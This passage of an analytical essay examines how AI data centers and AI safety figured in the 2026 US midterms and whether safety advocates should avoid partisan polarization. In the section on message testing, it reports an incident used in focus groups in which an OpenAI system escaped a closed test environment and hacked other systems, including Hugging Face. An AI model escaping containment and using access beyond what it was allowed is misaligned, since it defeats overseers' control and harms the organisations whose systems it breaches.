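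Democrats may also have been responding to real complaints. As companies planned more data centers, more people had one proposed nearby, and a politician who wanted to help them would have acted much like one who only wanted their votes. The evidence fits the claim that Democrats saw the issue as a route to power, but it cannot show whether that mattered more to them than helping these people.

### Why Republicans did not match them

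A party that cares only about votes should copy a popular position instead of opposing it, and some Republicans did. Donalds promised to protect Floridians from data centers that raise electricity bills, later supported state AI regulation, and won. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had predicted that his state would be the center of AI development, but during the campaign he said it would stop issuing permits for new data centers. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only" and beat him. Abbott's late change may have looked insincere, but two races are too few to show whether he would have won by changing earlier.

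Trump made it harder for other Republicans to change position. He said communities that reject data centers would become "backwards and poor," so a Republican who campaigned against data centers had to contradict the party's leader. In Ohio, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had warned that data centers were an "anchor" around Husted's neck. Republicans still spent nothing on advertisements about data centers there, while Democrats spent nearly $28 million. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, 45.1% to 50%.

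Money may have influenced Republicans as well. Joe Miller and Stephen Morris report in the Arabic newspaper Al Bayan that Republican campaign groups received more than $600 million from technology donors, but do not claim that the donations bought any particular position. Many Republicans also believe that data centers create jobs and help the country compete with China. An anonymous party operative told NPR, in a report carried by KERA News, that the party was not commenting publicly because its members disagreed.

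### Electricity bills, corporate power or alignment?

The position most Democrats adopted was about electricity bills and the power of large companies. Tech Oversight searched for advertisements with terms such as "data center," "big tech" and "kids online," so its count of campaigns could include many that never mentioned dangerous AI. It found some candidates who warned about it, but living costs and corruption were the most common themes.

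Voters gave similar reasons. In answers to an open-ended question about data centers in the August survey, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed general distrust of AI and the industry, which is closer to concern about AI safety but could just as easily reflect anger at the companies.

Newsweek also scored every member of Congress from 1 (skeptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic), using votes and public statements. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats averaged 1.97, but the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. The small gap on regulation is surprising because the parties often disagree about state AI laws. It may partly reflect how Newsweek combined different questions into one score.

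A few winning Democrats campaigned on catastrophic risk. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for AI. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, won a House seat. These Democrats could make AI safety more prominent in their party, but their victories are weak evidence that voters chose them for it.

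After the election, a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground races, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). This suggests that voters in those races trust Democrats more on data centers for now. But Climate Power had campaigned on the issue, and the result doesn't show which party voters trust to prevent an AI catastrophe.

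### Republicans after the election

Some Republicans responded to the defeat by moving toward the Democratic position. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Senator Hawley urged his party to act before losing its majority and called for a moratorium on data centers. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) quotes a description of him as the highest-ranking Republican to support a national moratorium. In Miller and Morris's article, Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser wants the party to distance itself from Musk and other technology leaders, and activist Amy Kremer says Republicans bet on AI money and ignored their voters.

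Trump did not join them. Days after the election, he threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers overseas. If other Republicans follow Hawley anyway, the gap between the parties on data centers could shrink, and Democrats would lose much of their advantage.

AI companies now have a reason to seek Democratic allies. Miller and Morris report that several technology companies hired lobbyists with closer ties to Democrats, and that OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, a daughter of the Democrats' Senate leader. If the industry gives more of its money to Democrats, the party may have to choose between donors and voters, as Republicans did in 2026.

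## Can advocates keep AI safety from polarizing, and should they?

After the midterms, some groups set out to make AI a Democratic issue. Tomorrow Together announced an initial $1.1 million research program on how to talk to voters about AI (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*). Guardrails Alliance sent every Democratic office in Congress a memo urging the party to make AI accountability part of its message (Holzman, *How to Channel Voters' Anxieties About Data Centers*). People who want safer AI disagree about whether these efforts help their cause.

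### Staying out of party politics

Many people in the AI safety movement think advocates should try hard to prevent polarization. If opposition to AI safety becomes part of a party's identity, that party could block laws for years, as happened with climate change. The parties have not yet settled on their positions, and people who hold this view think advocates can still influence them.

They therefore want spokespeople from both parties, and equal access to research for conservative and liberal journalists. They also want advocates to stay neutral toward AI ethics, neither merging with it nor attacking it, and to avoid unrelated causes. Advocates need positions on licensing and treaties, but not on housing or the Middle East. A researcher who testifies about deceptive models one day and campaigns for abortion rights the next gives some senators a reason to discount the testimony.

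The AI Policy Institute already does some of this. It shares its polls with senior policymakers in both parties, and team member Mark Beall co-wrote an article on superintelligence for the New York Post, a conservative newspaper.

Some evidence suggests that messengers matter. *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (Goldberg et al., 2021) tested a month of online videos designed to appeal to Republicans in two competitive congressional districts. The share of Republicans there who accepted that climate change was real, harmful and caused by people rose by several percentage points. Biden's executive order is evidence that advocates should keep AI safety separate from other causes, because it put safety tests alongside racial equity and Republicans mostly attacked the racial equity part.

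But opponents can politicize an issue no matter what its advocates do. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026) notes that Trump loyalist Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders agreed that AI was too dangerous to continue without a plan. Trump still called the warnings an "AI Hoax" by the "Radical Left" and compared them to global warming, which he called a scam.

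Avoiding other causes also makes it harder to find allies, since unions, churches and parents' groups all have causes of their own. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew a couple of hundred people at most, mostly white men, some carrying signs few passers-by would have understood. It argues that the movement may need a broader base to get what it wants.

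### Settling the details quietly

Leicht thinks advocates should often want less attention, because politicians who take up AI will attach it to whatever they already campaign on, and voters will struggle to tell which changes in their lives AI caused. A recession could therefore lead to harsh AI laws and a boom to none, regardless of how dangerous AI is.

This matters most for measures that do harm if they are slightly wrong. For example, if a law required tests before a model's public release, a company could avoid them by using the model only inside its own laboratory, where outsiders would know less about it. Leicht puts international treaties and rules for the most advanced models in this category. He wants companies and advocates to agree on them before they become campaign issues, much as the "Secret Congress" argument would suggest. He also proposes that the two sides coordinate their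 political spending to keep politicians talking about other things.

He accepts that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs, cannot pass without public pressure. For these, he wants advocates to prepare good proposals before politicians look for them. He also thinks public anger is useful for stopping things. The ban on state AI laws failed partly because people who agreed on little else all opposed it.

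Leicht worries that his approach is undemocratic because it delays the public's say. He answers that elected representatives may try to solve a problem during their term and let voters judge the result. But voters can judge only what they know about, and coordinated spending to keep AI out of campaigns would leave them knowing less. Many people already have a view on regulating AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 80% of adults would let the federal government block an AI system found to pose a risk.

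The other main objection is that AI companies won't compromise unless the public forces them to. Leading the Future's spending against Alex Bores supports this. Quiet negotiation may also favor whoever has more lobbyists. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society groups did.

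Leicht replies that if companies refuse moderate rules, they gain a few months of freedom and then face angrier voters and worse laws. The midterms made that threat more believable. Leicht favors quiet negotiators and criticizes campaigners, but companies will fear public anger only if they expect someone to mobilize it, so the negotiators depend partly on the campaigners.

It may also be too late to avoid attention. In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a congressional candidate describes planning not to mention AI for the first few months of a campaign, but being asked about it by voters at every event in the first week. Polls suggest most voters were less preoccupied with AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June. It found 27% thought AI was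 likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of respondents named AI as one of their top two issues.

### If the parties will divide anyway

Some people in the movement think all of this exaggerates advocates' influence. They argue that candidates in a two-party system need to please primary voters and distinguish themselves from their opponents, so any issue voters care about enough will divide the parties. On this view, AI safety will become partisan once it is prominent, and advocates can at most delay that.

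Frances Lee's findings on presidents make this plausible, but "inevitable" is too strong. The ozone hole was major news when the Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, and Canadian parties, unlike American ones, did not divide over COVID-19 in its early months. But the first case is from another era and the second is from another country, so they are only moderately reassuring about the United States in 2026.

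Even if the parties divide, the size of the gap matters because Democrats will still need a few Republican votes to end a filibuster. A testing law can get through the Senate if ten Republican senators support it, but probably not if only two do. Advocates who cannot prevent a partisan gap might still influence its size.

Delaying polarization can be valuable too. A law that passes before the parties divide is hard to repeal afterward, because its supporters can filibuster the repeal. Someone who believes that polarization is inevitable therefore has good reason to follow Leicht's advice and act early.

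### Can one party's pressure move the other?

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that advocates should welcome partisan support. He says that adopting a popular demand makes a politician look better without making the demand look worse. He thinks Trump may be the only person who can halt the development of more powerful AI, and that changing Trump's mind will require far more public attention. Many people with the largest audiences are partisan, so Lovely wants their help. He also supports funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk.

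His main examples are two retreats by Trump on tariffs. In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on most countries, then suspended many of them a week later. Democrats had attacked the tariffs, but stock and bond prices had also fallen, and Trump mentioned the bond market when he explained his decision. The second retreat fits Lovely's argument better. In November 2025 Trump lifted tariffs on foods such as beef and coffee, soon after Democrats had won state elections by campaigning on prices. But he kept many other unpopular tariffs, and when the Supreme Court struck down much of his program in 2026, he announced new ones under a different law.

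The second retreat was in Minneapolis, where federal immigration agents killed two American citizens in January 2026. The next month, the administration announced that it would end its large operation there. Democrats had fiercely criticized the operation, but some Republicans had also called for an investigation. Trump kept his broader immigration policy, and he may not have needed to give up more than this one operation. NPR's *Even as anxieties grow under Trump* (2026) describes two focus groups held in May 2026 with 12 North Carolina voters who had switched from Biden to Trump. Their moderator, Rich Thau, said many of them cared more about Trump's overall record on immigration than about the incidents that had caused him trouble.

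Lovely also points out that Republican criticism of Biden's border policy did not make Biden want a looser one. He restricted asylum in June 2024. But a few months earlier, Senate Republicans had blocked a bipartisan border bill after Trump came out against it. A party that gains from a popular demand may not want the other side to satisfy it, and Democrats could likewise be tempted to block an AI law if Trump offered them one before the 2028 election.

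In Lovely's last example, many right-wing social media users praised Sanders for opposing Flock cameras, which record license plates. Their praise shows that some conservatives can agree with a politician they dislike, but it doesn't show how many voters would.

The release of government files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein is a better example than any of these. Trump called the demand for them a Democratic hoax, and he later described warnings about AI in much the same way. In November 2025 four House Republicans joined every Democrat in forcing a vote on a bill to release the files. Trump then reversed himself, and the House passed the bill 427 to 1. Democrats' pressure worked, but they also needed Republican support.

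There are also counterexamples. In 2013 about 90% of Americans told pollsters they supported background checks for all gun buyers, and President Obama campaigned for a bill to expand them. The bill got only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed, four of them from Republicans. In 2016, after campaigns by gun-rights groups, Maine voters rejected expanded checks by about 52% to 48%, and Nevada voters approved them by less than a percentage point. The debate over barriers on the Mexican border is evidence that a partisan champion can make an idea look worse. In 2006, 26 Democratic senators voted to build hundreds of miles of fencing, but after Trump made a wall his best-known promise, few Democrats would defend one.

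A partisan campaign can give politicians more reason to support a law while also dividing the parties over it. Suppose there are 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, and 42 of the Democrats and 38 of the Republicans want a law that requires safety tests. If 2% of supporters and 2% of opponents would change their vote over the law, supporting it gains a candidate 1.6 votes and loses 0.4. Now suppose a Democratic campaign raises both shares to 10% but reduces the number of Republican supporters from 38 to 23. Supporting the law now gains 6.5 votes and loses 3.5, for a net gain of 3 votes instead of 1.2. But most Republicans now oppose the law, and a Republican senator who votes for it risks losing a primary.

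Trump cannot run for president again, so even a large number of votes may not sway him. Investors wanted him to retreat on tariffs, but they would probably press him not to halt AI development, because a halt could cause share prices to fall. Lovely acknowledges that this would make Trump extremely hard to persuade.

So far, Trump has responded to the pressure with insults and a voluntary accord that required little of him. The insults do not seem to have ended Republican concern. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that 59% of Republicans in Iowa, 60% in Michigan and 54% in Ohio agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. But Guardrails Action, an advocacy group, helped conduct the poll. Without an earlier poll of the same voters, the results also can't show whether Trump changed any minds.

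### Messages that worked with both sides

Thau's firm, Engagious, tests and refines messages for clients, according to Engagious' *Swing Voter Project*. On July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, 2026, it tested messages about AI risk on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not identify the funder or give the number of participants.

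The message that worked with all four groups began with current problems such as job losses, data centers and harm to children. It then described a recent incident, moved on to possible catastrophes, and ended with six policies:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- mandatory reports of incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- state safety laws if Congress does nothing
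- more say for citizens over data centers

In the July round, participants supported these policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. But warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, convinced liberals more than conservatives that a catastrophe was plausible. For the August round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI system had escaped a closed test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the incident was much more persuasive than the warnings. The firm also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole difference.

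Conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation" and worried more about China getting AI chips. Some conservative men feared that American rules would not restrain China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

Small focus groups can help explain why an argument fails, but they cannot measure public opinion. Even if Engagious had chosen 12 voters at random, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about 28 points. The opposing script also made optimistic claims about technology, which participants found weak. In a real campaign, conservatives might instead hear Trump call the whole subject a left-wing hoax. The background-check votes show how much support can disappear once opponents campaign.

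A larger study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), supports starting with present harms. It tested messages on 1,063 people and found that harms close to everyday life, such as losing work, raised more concern than extinction. But starting with present harms conflicts with the advice to avoid other causes. A message that opens with data centers may persuade individual conservatives, since many Republicans also oppose local data centers, but it ties AI safety to an issue that Democrats campaigned on far more than Republicans did.

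### What earlier evidence favors

None of the research on how issues become partisan tested these strategies directly, but some of it makes one strategy look better than another.

| Earlier finding | Strategy it favors | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| A party's endorsement reversed students' preferences between two welfare plans | Messengers from both parties | The samples were small and the plans invented |
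| The first ten answers strongly influenced which party supported a new statement | Recruiting both parties early | Many politicians have now taken sides on AI |
| Presidential involvement made party-line votes more likely | Quiet agreement | Reagan's support helped the ozone treaty |
| No statement about AI made people clearly more willing to sign a petition | Quiet agreement | The invented politician had no party or opponent |
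| The parties divided over climate change even though John McCain supported limits on emissions | Planning for division | The parties did not divide over ozone protection in the 1980s |
| Ted Cruz voted to remove the measure against state AI laws that he had championed | Public pressure | Blocking a law is easier than passing one |
| Greg Abbott turned against new data centers during his campaign | Partisan pressure | He lost anyway, and Trump did not change position |

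Most of the evidence that public pressure works comes from efforts to stop something unpopular, whereas quiet agreement has been more useful for passing legislation. Advocates who want a complicated testing law therefore have more reason to follow Leicht than those who want to stop Congress from overriding state laws. Advocates who want to halt AI development have more reason to follow Lovely, because a quiet deal is unlikely to achieve that.

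### Protecting research

A campaign for regulation can succeed with one united party and a few supporters from the other, and it has to win only once. But alignment research needs new public money every year, whichever party controls Congress. If one party comes to see a research program as belonging to its opponents, the program could lose its funding in the next budget.

Research also depends on trust. In 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The economist Floyd Jiuyun Zhang later ran an experiment with 4,260 participants and told some of them about the endorsement. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), he reported that Trump supporters who learned of it trusted the journal much less and were less likely to request its articles about vaccines. Learning of the endorsement did little to change participants'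 views of either candidate.

An alignment lab that endorsed candidates might similarly lose the trust of Republicans who need to know whether a model deceives its testers. Researchers can still tell Congress what they found and which policies might help, but they have a stronger reason than campaigners to stay out of elections and to publish methods that skeptical outsiders can check.

Keeping research separate from campaigning is difficult when the same people and donors support both. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that additional effort now does more good in advocacy, and cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders ranked advocacy, policy and governance as top priorities. If researchers follow this advice and become campaigners, the public will find it harder to tell research from campaigning. Separate organizations with their own staff and money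 would help, though politicians who want to discredit the research could still point to personal connections.

Campaigners could also win all six policies in Engagious's message without helping alignment research, because none of them would directly fund it. Conservative arguments for alignment may be a better way to win that funding, because a Republican who opposes licensing can still vote for research that makes American AI more reliable. They would be less likely to do so if they saw the research as a first step toward licensing.
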